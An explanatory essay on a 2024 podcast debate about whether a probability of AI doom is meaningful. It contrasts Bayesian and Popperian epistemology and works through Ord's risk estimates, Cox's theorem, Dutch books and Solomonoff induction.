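# Can AI Doom Have a Probability? The Debate Between Vaden Masrani, Ben Chugg and Liron Shapira

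## The debate and the two theories of knowledge behind it

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A, and people who worry about AI use it as shorthand when they compare views. Their estimates vary widely. Among people who appeared on one podcast in 2024, the economist Robin Hanson put the figure below 1%, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch at 85% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.999%, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, an online catalogue of the show.

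A spread that wide makes it fair to ask whether these people are measuring anything. *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates released on 8 November 2024, is about that question. The host, Liron Shapira, debates Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments. They spend almost all of the episode's roughly two hours and fifty minutes on epistemology, the study of how people know what they know, because all three think their disagreement about AI starts there.

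### The speakers

Shapira is a software engineer and investor who has headed a counselling startup, Relationship Hero. He began reading Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 and says he has changed his mind little since. Yudkowsky's essays on the forum LessWrong teach a style of reasoning based on probability and argue that superintelligent AI would very likely kill everyone. Shapira adopted both the reasoning style and the argument about AI, and during the debate he jokingly called himself a "stochastic parrot" for Yudkowsky's position. He put his P(doom) at 50% in 2024 and gave the same figure in 2026 in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*.

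Both guests have a background in probability. Masrani wrote his doctorate in a machine-learning lab that specialised in Bayesian methods, and read Karl Popper in the evenings. Chugg studied mathematics and computer science and, at the time of the debate, was working on a doctorate in statistics and machine learning. He came to the argument from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often uses numerical estimates of catastrophic risk. The two grew up together in Calgary. They launched their podcast, Increments, in May 2020, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Increments*. Masrani says their long fight over effective altruism began in the first ten episodes.

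### The opening exchange

Shapira asks every guest on his show for a P(doom). Chugg declined to give one, saying that any number he gave would change from day to day and rest on a hunch he would not defend or bet on. Masrani said he had a principle against putting numbers on his beliefs, but he did say that AI doom belongs in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse.

Shapira then asked whether Masrani and Chugg had even a ballpark figure for the chance that humanity would go extinct, or fall back to the level of cavemen, in the next hundred years from any cause, not just AI. Masrani called the question meaningless. When Shapira asked whether the chance was more than one in a million, Masrani would not say that either. Instead he offered a comparison with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it.

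When Shapira proposed comparing extinction with the impact of a large asteroid, Chugg explained why he would treat the two differently. Astronomers can put numbers on the asteroid risk because they have counts of asteroids and a physical theory of how they move. Nobody has a comparable model of geopolitics. Chugg thinks nuclear war within a century is possible and worries about how well deterrence will hold, but he objected to expressing that worry as a probability.

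So Shapira set numbers aside as well. He said that he goes through life feeling that humanity is on a rickety bridge, and that he would put the chance of its collapse this century above 5%. He asked Masrani and Chugg whether the bridge seemed solid or rickety to them, and Masrani said it seemed solid. Shapira then asked whether he would still have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis. Masrani replied, "Not in that circumstance, no."

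This is a real concession, because it means that Masrani's confidence comes in degrees and responds to events. A follower of Shapira's school would say that Masrani therefore has a credence, a degree of belief expressible as a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the rules of probability, and is merely declining to state it. Masrani answered that strength of belief differs from probability. He will say how strongly he believes something, but once that becomes a number, people compare it with numbers that have a quite different origin. This is somewhat awkward, since ranking human extinction alongside Roko's basilisk also compares very unlike things. His defence would have to be that he was ranking his own beliefs and made no claim about how often anything happens.

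### Bayes' theorem

Shapira's view is Bayesian epistemology, which holds that rational belief consists of credences and that people should revise them by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. The theorem bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman, though Pierre-Simon Laplace did more to turn it into a general method. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

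P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E|H) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall chance of seeing the evidence, averaged over every hypothesis under consideration. The result, P(H|E), is the posterior, the credence a person should hold after seeing the evidence.

Suppose a kitchen light fails one evening. From past experience, you give 80% to a dead bulb and 20% to a power cut. Then you notice that the fridge is silent. In a power cut it would certainly be silent, but its motor is off about half the time anyway, so with a dead bulb the chance of silence is 50%. The overall chance of silence is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the posterior for a power cut is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33%. You then look outside and see that every window across the street is dark. Suppose this has a 90% chance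 in a power cut and a 5% chance otherwise, whatever the fridge is doing. The same calculation, starting from 33%, raises the probability of a power cut to 90%.

A person who updates this way adjusts the weight of each hypothesis rather than dropping one belief and adopting another. Shapira stressed this when Masrani asked whether "updating" was just another word for changing one's mind. He described his mind as a community of weighted hypotheses that all contribute to every prediction. If a new poll shifts an election forecast by one point, the favourite may change, but he considered both outcomes possible before the poll and still does.

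### Conjecture and refutation

Masrani and Chugg defend critical rationalism, the view of the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) that knowledge grows by guessing at explanations and trying to refute them, never by justifying them. Chugg compared this process to learning to ride a bicycle, where you try something, fall off and correct the mistake. By his account, the philosophers of the Vienna Circle, Popper's contemporaries, were asking how science could justify its claims to certainty, and Popper rejected the question. Critical rationalists hold that people can look for the truth and get closer to it, but can never establish that they have found it.

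Above all, Popper rejected induction, the inference of general or future truths from repeated observations. A failed prediction shows that the theory, or something assumed in the test, is false, but a successful prediction does not prove the theory true, because any finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many theories. Popper also held that observation is always selective and needs a prior interest or problem to guide it. In a passage from *Conjectures and Refutations* reproduced by My Podcast Data, he borrows the example of a hungry animal, which sorts its surroundings into edible and inedible things. If he is right, nobody first collects neutral data and then derives a theory from them, even though Newton said he had arrived at his own theory by induction.

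A Popperian in the dark kitchen would treat the power cut as a guess and look for evidence against it. A humming fridge would refute it. Bayes' theorem gives the same result, because the hum has a likelihood of zero in a power cut, so the posterior probability of a power cut is also zero. Refutation can therefore look like the extreme case of a Bayesian update, which helps to explain why Shapira called the two philosophies more similar than different.

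The two theories disagree about the hypothesis that the bulb is dead. With only two hypotheses on the list, the Bayesian calculation raises its probability to 100%. For Popper, it has survived a test but gained no probability, and somebody may yet think of another explanation, such as a faulty switch. Masrani raised the point more generally by asking Shapira where Bayesians get their hypotheses, as opposed to how they choose their priors. Shapira replied that he gets his from the same places as anyone else, and that the theoretical ideal behind this everyday practice is Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible hypothesis at once. Masrani's own answer was that he does not know where hypotheses come from, which leaves critical rationalism with the same gap. Popper's account starts with the guess and leaves its origin to psychologists and neuroscientists, and Masrani thinks explaining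 it would amount to solving artificial general intelligence.

Chugg illustrated the difference with a satellite. Its engineers rely on general relativity, although physicists know that the theory breaks down at very small scales. A Bayesian therefore cannot give it a probability of one, but no engineer designs an orbit from a weighted average of rival theories. Shapira answered that what matters is the prediction. Every hypothesis to which he gives appreciable weight agrees about where the satellite will go, so he can be more than 99% confident of that. He added that if engineers were unsure whether some effect would matter, a Bayesian and a Popperian would both tell them to run a test, and Chugg agreed. This is an adequate account of how to launch satellites, but it doesn't answer the guests' question of what credence anyone should have in a theory that is extremely useful and known to be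 false.

Popper's method also covers theories that no experiment can test, which matters for claims about the distant future. He thought such a theory could still be criticized as an attempt to solve a problem. One can ask whether it solves the problem, whether it does so better than its rivals, or whether it merely moves the difficulty elsewhere. Masrani and Chugg want this kind of discussion when they refuse to put a number on doom and ask for the argument.

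Much of this reached them through David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist whose books *The Fabric of Reality* and *The Beginning of Infinity* have brought Popper many of his current readers. Explanation is central to Deutsch's account of knowledge. He says that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that if its details were changed, it would no longer explain what it is supposed to explain. Masrani traces his campaign against Bayesianism to about one page of *The Beginning of Infinity*, but he warned Shapira against treating Deutsch and Popper as interchangeable. After five years of reading Deutsch, he assumed he understood Popper's *Conjectures and Refutations*, then found when he read it that he had not. He named one doctrinal difference, Deutsch's claim that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation. Deutsch derives this claim from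 the theory of computation, and Masrani finds no counterpart to it in Popper.

### What the speakers agree on

The two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests, since both reject certainty. Bayesians like Shapira avoid credences of exactly 0 or 1, and Popperians treat every theory as a guess that may later be refuted.

Both also accept statistics where there are data, and nobody in the debate objected to a probability for an asteroid strike. Masrani said he had many positive things to say about Bayesian methods in statistics and engineering. He accepts Bayesian statistics, which uses Bayes' theorem to analyse data within a stated model. He and Chugg have long distinguished this from Bayesian epistemology on their own show.

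The third, less obvious point came up when Chugg asked Shapira whether the world itself contains a correct probability of nuclear war, which people's estimates try to match. Shapira said no. He said that probability is in the mind of whoever builds the model, and that one may as well treat the universe as deterministic. Masrani agreed entirely, and Chugg was content to proceed on that basis. Here the guests disagreed with Popper, who argued for indeterminism and thought that some probabilities are real physical tendencies, which he called propensities. So none of the three thinks that P(doom) has a true value out in the world, like the mass of a planet, that Hanson and Yampolskiy are estimating with different degrees of success.

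The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Masrani does not object to a ten-point scale for strength of belief, like those doctors and survey-takers use. Chugg imagined two people who put the chance of nuclear annihilation at one in ten and one in fifty. They would have to compare their reasons, for instance about the incentives of governments, and he supported that. A Bayesian would then write down a revised number, which Chugg would leave out. The dispute is over whether that last step adds anything, and whether the number may be used in the same calculations as a figure for asteroid risk.

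The disagreement was narrow, but it took up the whole conversation. Near the end, Shapira suggested as a compromise that following Popper's advice might be the best way for a limited human brain to approximate the Bayesian ideal. Masrani rejected this at once because the Bayesian ideal is a form of induction, and Popper built his philosophy in opposition to induction. They had not yet discussed superintelligence. In their notes to the episode, Chugg and Masrani estimated that they had got only about halfway through the first subject, and they promised a second part within weeks. The second part appeared on Doom Debates on 19 November 2024 and lasts two hours and 21 minutes. My Podcast Data lists its topics as the argument for AI doom, the possible power of intelligence, creativity and the creation of knowledge, and the goals that an advanced AI might pursue.

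## Masrani and Chugg's case against a number for doom

The number Masrani and Chugg most want to discredit comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord estimates the chance that various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and a collapse or dystopia from which people never recover.

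| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
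| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought even this was too confident, because a person might still not know the right order of magnitude after years of study.

The speakers quoted the book from memory and made mistakes. Masrani put the risk from volcanoes at one in a million, which is Ord's figure for asteroids, and Shapira put Ord's estimate for nuclear war at around 10%, a hundred times too high. The corrections don't affect the objection, since Ord still rates AI a thousand times more dangerous than supervolcanoes.

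### Two quantities with one name

Masrani thinks Ord uses the word "probability" for two different kinds of number. Scientists get the asteroid figure by counting, but the AI figure is a guess, and printing both in one column makes the guess look more reliable than it is. Masrani had already called this "equating made up numbers to real data" in the discussion of his *A case against strong longtermism* (2020). In the debate he proposed giving the two kinds of probability different names, or at least different subscripts.

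The asteroid figure does have a different origin. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts but no civilisation-ending ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) explain that the frequency of impacts depends on their energy in a regular way, so researchers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones. Researchers also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to help work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

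AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) describes how Ord also checks natural risks as a whole against the fact that humans have already survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82%.

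There is no such record for AI. Ord starts with an initial impression of a risk and adjusts it to the scientific evidence, according to *Summary of The Precipice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. For AI, according to Risk Frontiers' *Ranking of potential causes of human extinction*, he takes a 50% chance that AI smarter than humans arrives this century, which he considers a typical expert view, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to keep control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%, but both inputs are opinions.

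Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, say that people who forecast human extinction from AI lack a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster can calculate a frequency. A car insurer can use drivers of the same age in the same city. AI forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters cannot use any of these to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Without past cases or a reliable theory, forecasters can only guess.

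They do not go as far as Masrani. They largely accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle, but they object to basing public policy on these particular estimates. They also treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, placing coin tosses, car accidents and Greece's possible exit from the euro on one scale, with AI extinction far beyond them. This seems right, and it fits Ord's list better than a division into two kinds. His supervolcano figure, for example, depends partly on geologists' estimates of how often giant eruptions happen and partly on somebody's judgment of whether one would bring down civilisation for good.

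Masrani would instead have people rate the strength of their beliefs on a ten-point scale, as long as nobody calls the result a probability. Shapira replied that if people left a meeting about nuclear war agreeing that the danger was "too close for comfort", he would translate this as somewhere between 1% and 20%. Masrani said that this translation was exactly what he wanted to cut out.

Shapira's other reply is stronger. He admitted that he could not say whether the chance of nuclear war this century was 1%, 5% or 90%, but he was confident that it was more than ten times as likely as a large asteroid impact, which he put below one in a million. Anyone who agrees has compared an event of one of Masrani's two kinds with an event of the other. If the asteroid's chance is about one in a million, they must also think the chance of nuclear war is above 1 in 100,000. They could then ask whether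 nuclear war is more likely than rolling a six, or than drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack. Most people would answer some of these questions and get stuck on others, and their answers would give a range for the probability of nuclear war.

Masrani and Chugg are right that this doesn't produce an exact figure. But a range is still a statement about probability, and to avoid making one they would have to reject the comparison with the asteroid. In the debate they neither accepted nor rejected it. Chugg asked what ideal Shapira's estimates were supposed to approximate, and the conversation moved on.

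### Whether the number adds anything

Chugg imagined two analysts, one who puts the chance of nuclear annihilation at 1 in 10 and another who puts it at 1 in 50, to argue that the number contributes nothing. He thinks that all the value comes from comparing their reasons, and that the revised number at the end comes "out of nothing".

This is hard to fault as an account of how people settle disagreements, but numbers can help people find the disagreement in the first place. Aird went through Ord's estimates and found several of them surprisingly high. One was the 1 in 1,000 for environmental damage other than climate change, which is the same as Ord's estimate for nuclear war and ten times his estimate for natural pandemics. Aird only suspected this was wrong and had no real argument, but knew what to ask about. If Ord had called all three "serious concerns", Aird would have had nothing to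 query.

Numbers matter more when a decision involves comparing several risks. Suppose a government has good reasons to fund either of two programmes but can afford only one. The first would halve the risk from asteroids, and the second would cut the risk from nuclear war by 1%. On Ord's figures, the asteroid programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 in 10 million, and the nuclear programme lowers it by 100 in 10 million. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the nuclear programme is twenty times better, and it remains better unless the risk of nuclear catastrophe is below 1 in 20,000.

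So Chugg's analysts would not need to settle their dispute before advising this government, because 1 in 10 and 1 in 50 lead to the same choice. But the officials need to judge whether the risk is above or below 1 in 20,000, and they can't do that from a list of reasons until somebody decides how much weight to give them. If the officials think the risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, they can't settle the choice by arithmetic, and a single figure from the middle of that range would hide this.

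Masrani worries that people hear only the single figure. He guessed that it had reached more than ten million listeners through Ord's podcast appearances. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly cite Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. They think experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

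A reader also commented under their essay that a policymaker needs to know how much a given measure would change the risk, and can't learn this from P(doom) alone. One can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because the risk comes entirely from what people do, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. All of this is a good reason never to publish a number on its own, but it doesn't show that a government can choose which dangers to prioritize without estimates.

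### Cox's theorem and the duty to have credences

Some Bayesians hold that credences are not optional. Yudkowsky has written that the laws of probability are "laws, not suggestions". Masrani replies in his essay *The Credence Assumption* (2021) that these supposed laws depend on a theorem whose assumptions anyone may reject.

The physicist Richard Cox published the theorem in 1946. In the version that Masrani takes from the philosopher Mark Colyvan, it states that any measure of belief is isomorphic to a probability measure, which means that one could turn it into probabilities just by relabelling the scale. It has three assumptions:

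1. Belief is a real-valued function, so each proposition gets a single number.
2. A person's belief in not-A is a function of their belief in A.
3. A person's belief in "A and B" is a function of their belief in A given B and their belief in B.

Much of the derivation depends on the third assumption and its combining function, F. "(A and B) and C" means the same as "A and (B and C)", so F must give the same result for both groupings, which requires F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). If F is also continuous and increasing, and there are enough propositions to cover the scale, then F must be multiplication, perhaps on a stretched scale. This yields the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B), from which Bayes' theorem follows. The second assumption then makes the beliefs in A and not-A add up to 1.

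The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats the conclusion as a norm called probabilism, under which credences are real numbers that ought to obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no credence is negative, a logical truth gets 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B when A and B exclude each other.

Masrani rejects the first of Cox's assumptions, that every belief has a single number, which he calls the credence assumption. He quotes Kevin Van Horn, who defends the Bayesian view but concedes that this assumption is controversial. If every belief has one number, then for any two propositions, either one is more plausible or both are equally plausible. Yet a sensible person may have no view on whether AI doom is more plausible than life on Europa. *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an online exchange about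 Cox's theorem, also identifies the single number as the point where rival theories depart from probability. Dempster–Shafer theory, for instance, uses a pair of numbers, which lets it distinguish ignorance from a balanced 50%.

This is a fair objection to single numbers, but the best-known alternatives also use numbers. A person who adopts one of them still has a P(doom), but a vaguer one, given as a range. Van Horn also announced a newer theorem in *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, which derives the single number from other requirements instead of assuming it. Masrani could reject those requirements too, as one can with the premises of any theorem, but what matters is what he would have to give up by doing so.

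The usual argument that credences must follow the rules of probability is that people who break those rules can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Masrani imagines a person who gives a credence of 0.9 to a bizarre claim and 0.9 to its denial. This person would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and another 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. They would spend $1.80 and collect $1.00 either way. They can avoid a Dutch book only if the two credences add up to 1.

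*The Credence Assumption* goes too far in claiming that this argument disappears once a person stops granting the assumption. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the betting argument before Cox published his theorem, and it does not rely on that theorem. It requires only that a person name, for each proposition, a price at which they would take either side of a bet.

Masrani can refuse to name such prices. Suppose he would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if there is nuclear war, and would sell one for at least 60 cents. For a ticket on peace, he would pay at most 40 cents and sell for at least 90. He would then never pay more than 50 cents for the pair, which is certain to return a dollar, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him. But he would neither buy nor sell a war ticket at prices between 10 and 60 cents. He can decline those bets at a betting shop,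 but a government deciding whether to restrict AI can't avoid betting, because doing nothing is also a bet.

A commenter in *Re longtermism* (2021), a forum discussion of the essay, argued that beliefs may not need numbers, but that willingness to bet is much harder to exempt. Masrani recommends talking to people, brainstorming, taking advice and inventing new options. The commenter replied that these are ways of reaching a decision and provide no standard for judging one. A mountaineer shouldn't stare at the altimeter all the way up, but altitude is still the measure of a successful climb. The commenter no longer endorses these remarks, but Masrani's position does lack such a standard.

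Masrani would answer that Bayesianism has worse problems, because it leads to paradoxes, and he lists about a dozen. One is the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite average payout although nobody would pay much to play. The commenter objected that many of these paradoxes are about how to use probabilities, not how to assign them. This is true of St Petersburg, where every probability is known exactly.

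Bertrand's paradox, also on the list, supports Masrani's case better. It concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. If nothing in the problem specifies how to pick it, ignorance alone does not determine a number, and people who estimate P(doom) are in a similar position when they choose a prior.

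### Content against probability

Masrani's remaining argument comes from Popper and does not depend on disputing Cox's assumptions. For Popper, the content of a statement is everything that follows logically from it, so adding a claim never reduces the content. "Today is Monday" implies that today is not Tuesday. "Today is Monday and it is raining" implies this too, and also that it is not dry outside.

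Probability goes the other way. The chance that a randomly chosen day is a Monday is 1/7, or about 14%. If it rains on 30% of days, whatever the day of the week, the chance of a rainy Monday is 1/7 × 0.3, or about 4%. Writing Ct for content, the general rule is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A), while Ct(A and B) ≥ Ct(A)

Popper gives this pair of inequalities in *Conjectures and Refutations*, using the example of rain on Friday and fine weather on Saturday. A tautology such as "It is raining or it is not" has a probability of 1 and no content, while a contradiction has a probability of 0 and implies everything. Popper concluded that scientists who aimed at high probability would say as little as possible. The theories they admire, such as Newton's and Einstein's, rule out a great deal and so run a high risk of refutation. Masrani told Shapira that anyone who just wanted high probability could fill the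 textbooks with tautologies. He said that because scientists seek content, they must seek low probability, and that Bayesianism is therefore wrong.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because Bayesians can assign probabilities to statements without preferring the probable ones. They accept Popper's inequality, which is an elementary theorem of probability.

Bayesian updating also favors bold theories. The more surprising the evidence, the more it raises the credence in a theory that implied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers saw the Sun deflect starlight as Einstein had predicted. If a theory H implies evidence E, then P(E|H) is 1, and Bayes' theorem reduces to P(H|E) = P(H) / P(E). The probability of a theory with a prior of 1% rises to 1.1% if it correctly predicts something that physicists already thought 90% likely, and to 20%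 if they had thought it only 5% likely. Popper valued severe tests for much the same reason, though he denied that passing them makes a theory probable.

Scoring rules also favour informative forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Both forecasters' probabilities match how often it rains, but the second gets a better score of 0.09.

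This helps very little with doom. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which forecaster is better. A good record on ordinary questions therefore cannot show whether somebody's 1% for extinction should have been one in a million.

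### Helios and the spinning Earth

Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary is closely related to content, and Masrani illustrated it with two theories of the sunrise. The first is that the Sun rises because a god is happy. The god could be angry, or there could be six gods, and the theory would account for the sunrise equally well. The second is that the Earth is a spinning sphere. Changing the sphere to a cube changes the predicted sunrises, and observation refutes the new version.

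Shapira tested this by playing an ancient Greek who believes that Helios drives the Sun across the sky, wears golden sandals and is a friend of Zeus. The Greek can add fifty more such details from a text that nobody has altered for a thousand years. The story is a long conjunction, so by Popper's inequality it has a lot of content and a very low probability, but it is still a bad theory. This exposes a weakness in Masrani's argument as he first put it, because improbability alone doesn't make a theory good.

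Chugg answered by looking at empirical content, the part that observation could refute. The sandals make no difference to anything anyone could see. A spinning, tilted Earth has consequences for the seasons as well as for sunrise, and it fits with much else that people know about the world. Chugg thought empirical content was the more basic idea and that being hard to vary followed from it.

Shapira thought they were both describing Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, which Solomonoff induction makes precise. On this view, each unnecessary detail lowers a theory's prior probability without improving its predictions. Masrani objected that homeopathy is simpler than the periodic table, yet he prefers the periodic table. Shapira replied that simplicity only decides between theories that make the same predictions, and homeopathy predicts cures that don't happen. Shapira's argument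 was stronger here, and the Bayesian account explains quite well what is wrong with the sandals.

Masrani agreed that being hard to vary is a matter of degree. He thought the criterion was almost useless against other people's theories, since an astrologer will deny that astrology is easy to vary, but he recommended it for checking one's own. His example was the idea that a superintelligence could create a new reality whenever it wanted. He suspected that believers in AI doom give the machine whatever power their story needs at the time. They could answer him by specifying what such a system could not do, and neither the criticism nor the answer would require a probability.

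## Shapira's case for treating beliefs as probabilities

Shapira admits that he rarely calculates anything. When Chugg asked whether people do reason in a Bayesian way or merely ought to, Shapira gave the example of getting a can of Coke from the fridge. He opens the door from muscle memory while thinking about something else, without consulting 50,000 hypotheses about what might be inside. But he believes that when a habit like this works, it's because its structure is Bayesian, and that anyone whose reasoning lacked this structure would predict the world less well.

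Part of that structure is that a prediction averages over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. In the dark kitchen, the evidence had raised the probability of a power cut to 90% and left 10% for a dead bulb. Suppose you want to know whether the kettle will work. It can't in a power cut, and it certainly will if only the bulb is dead, so the probability that it works is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 10%. Shapira thinks his own mind does a much larger and rougher version of this calculation.

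Masrani said his mind works differently. Once he has enough evidence against a hypothesis, he drops it completely, and he revives it only if he finds a new reason to. In everyday life the difference is small, because a Bayesian who gives the hypothesis one chance in a million will also ignore it. But the Bayesian has a rule for how much new evidence should raise that probability, while Masrani has to judge for himself when to reconsider. Under the rule, evidence a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false would raise the probability to about 50%.

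Chugg thinks Shapira is wrong about both how brains work and how people should reason, but he cares far more about the second. He doesn't mind if Shapira believes that his own brain manipulates probabilities, as long as nobody puts those numbers alongside statistical ones.

### The satellite again

Shapira said he could be more than 99% confident of a satellite's path because every hypothesis he takes seriously predicts the same one. Chugg doubted that Shapira had ever held a set of theories with probabilities attached. He thought it more likely that good arguments had persuaded Shapira that relativity gets orbits right. Shapira described this as a charge of "retconning", or rewriting the past to fit the present, and accepted that it was fair. Masrani later said that one could also tell a Bayesian story about the discovery of the double helix, but only in hindsight.

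This is a serious problem for Bayesianism as a description of how people think, but less of a problem for Bayesianism as a standard for how they should think. A shopkeeper may give the right change without subtracting, but subtraction still determines what the right change is. Nobody can check a credence in a single event the way a customer can count change, so Shapira looked for support in the track records of prediction markets.

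Masrani also objected that satellite engineers need both general relativity and quantum mechanics, which contradict each other. He argued that if the two theories compete for probability, evidence for quantum mechanics should make engineers trust relativity less, and it doesn't.

A Bayesian can answer this by specifying which claim the probability applies to. "General relativity is exactly true" may deserve a credence near 0, while "general relativity predicts this orbit to within a metre" deserves one near 1. Quantum mechanics is no evidence against the claim about the orbit, which is the only one the engineers need. But to know that they can trust that claim, they have to understand where relativity works and where it fails, which is the kind of explanation Masrani and Chugg prioritize.

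### Solomonoff induction

Shapira's ideal reasoner starts with every possible hypothesis, so it never has to invent one. Ray Solomonoff described this ideal in the 1960s. The reasoner's observations form a string of ones and zeros, and its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could print such strings. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.

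Each program gets a weight of 2^(−length), with its length measured in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. This is the chance of writing that program by accident if you toss a coin for every bit. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defines the prior probability of a string x as a sum:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x

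The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) / M(x).

Suppose the data so far are 0101 and there are only two programs. One is 10 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program has 2^3 = 8 times the weight, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9 (about 89%). If a 0 appears, the longer program is ruled out, much as a refuted theory is for Popper. If there were more programs, the ones that predicted the 0 would keep their relative weights.

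Shapira said that this method provably gets the highest score at predicting the future. Solomonoff proved the slightly weaker result that the predictor's total error stays below a fixed limit if a computer could simulate the source of the data, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. A forecaster who happened to start with the right program would do better, especially early on.

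Nobody can build the ideal predictor because nobody can finish the sum. Some programs never halt, and no general procedure can identify all of them. People can approximate the predictor better by running more programs for longer, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* treats today's language models as approximations of this kind.

Shapira compared the ideal to a chess program that searches every possible sequence of moves. It would beat anyone but take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Even so, he said, whoever thought of it had made progress towards superhuman chess, and Chugg said this was fair. The analogy is too generous in one respect, because chess has a finite number of positions and the program would eventually finish, whereas Solomonoff's sum can't be completed even with unlimited time.

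Solomonoff's weights also depend on the choice of machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares a "natural" machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the reverse is true. After a run of zeros, users of the two machines may disagree about what comes next. Defenders reply that the predictions converge as data accumulate. The dilemma is that convergence is guaranteed only for the uncomputable ideal, and computable approximations may never agree.

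*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the method because it combines Occam's preference for simple hypotheses with Epicurus's practice of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that there is no universal prior, because any prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely. This is a problem for Shapira's claim to his guests that Solomonoff had shown how to get from no beliefs at all to provably the best ones, since the method still starts with a choice of machine.

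### Thinking of a new hypothesis

Chugg's main complaint was that the word "approximation" hides the difficulty. Nobody has thought of every hypothesis, and when people come up with a new one, the probabilities of their old ones already add up to 1. If someone in the dark kitchen thinks of a faulty switch, the combined probability of a power cut and a dead bulb must fall below 100%, but Bayes' theorem doesn't specify by how much. A careful Bayesian can reserve a few per cent for "something else" in advance, but nobody can calculate how likely the evidence would be if "something else" were true.

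Shapira replied that critical rationalists have no formal ideal. He compared his position to that of mathematicians, whose work can be described as a search through every possible formal proof. Chugg, who writes proofs himself, agreed that a finished proof can be translated into formal logic, but said that the hard part is coming up with it. Likewise, he thought matching each human idea to a Turing machine would not explain how people find the good ones.

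Neither side explained how people come up with hypotheses. Solomonoff's ideal gives a way to rank hypotheses once somebody has thought of them, but a person's P(doom) also depends on which futures they have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot list every relevant event for frontier AI, and that probability loses much of its meaning as a result. It recommends that analysts imagine possible disasters in a structured way before assigning losses and probabilities to them.

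### The coin that always lands the same way

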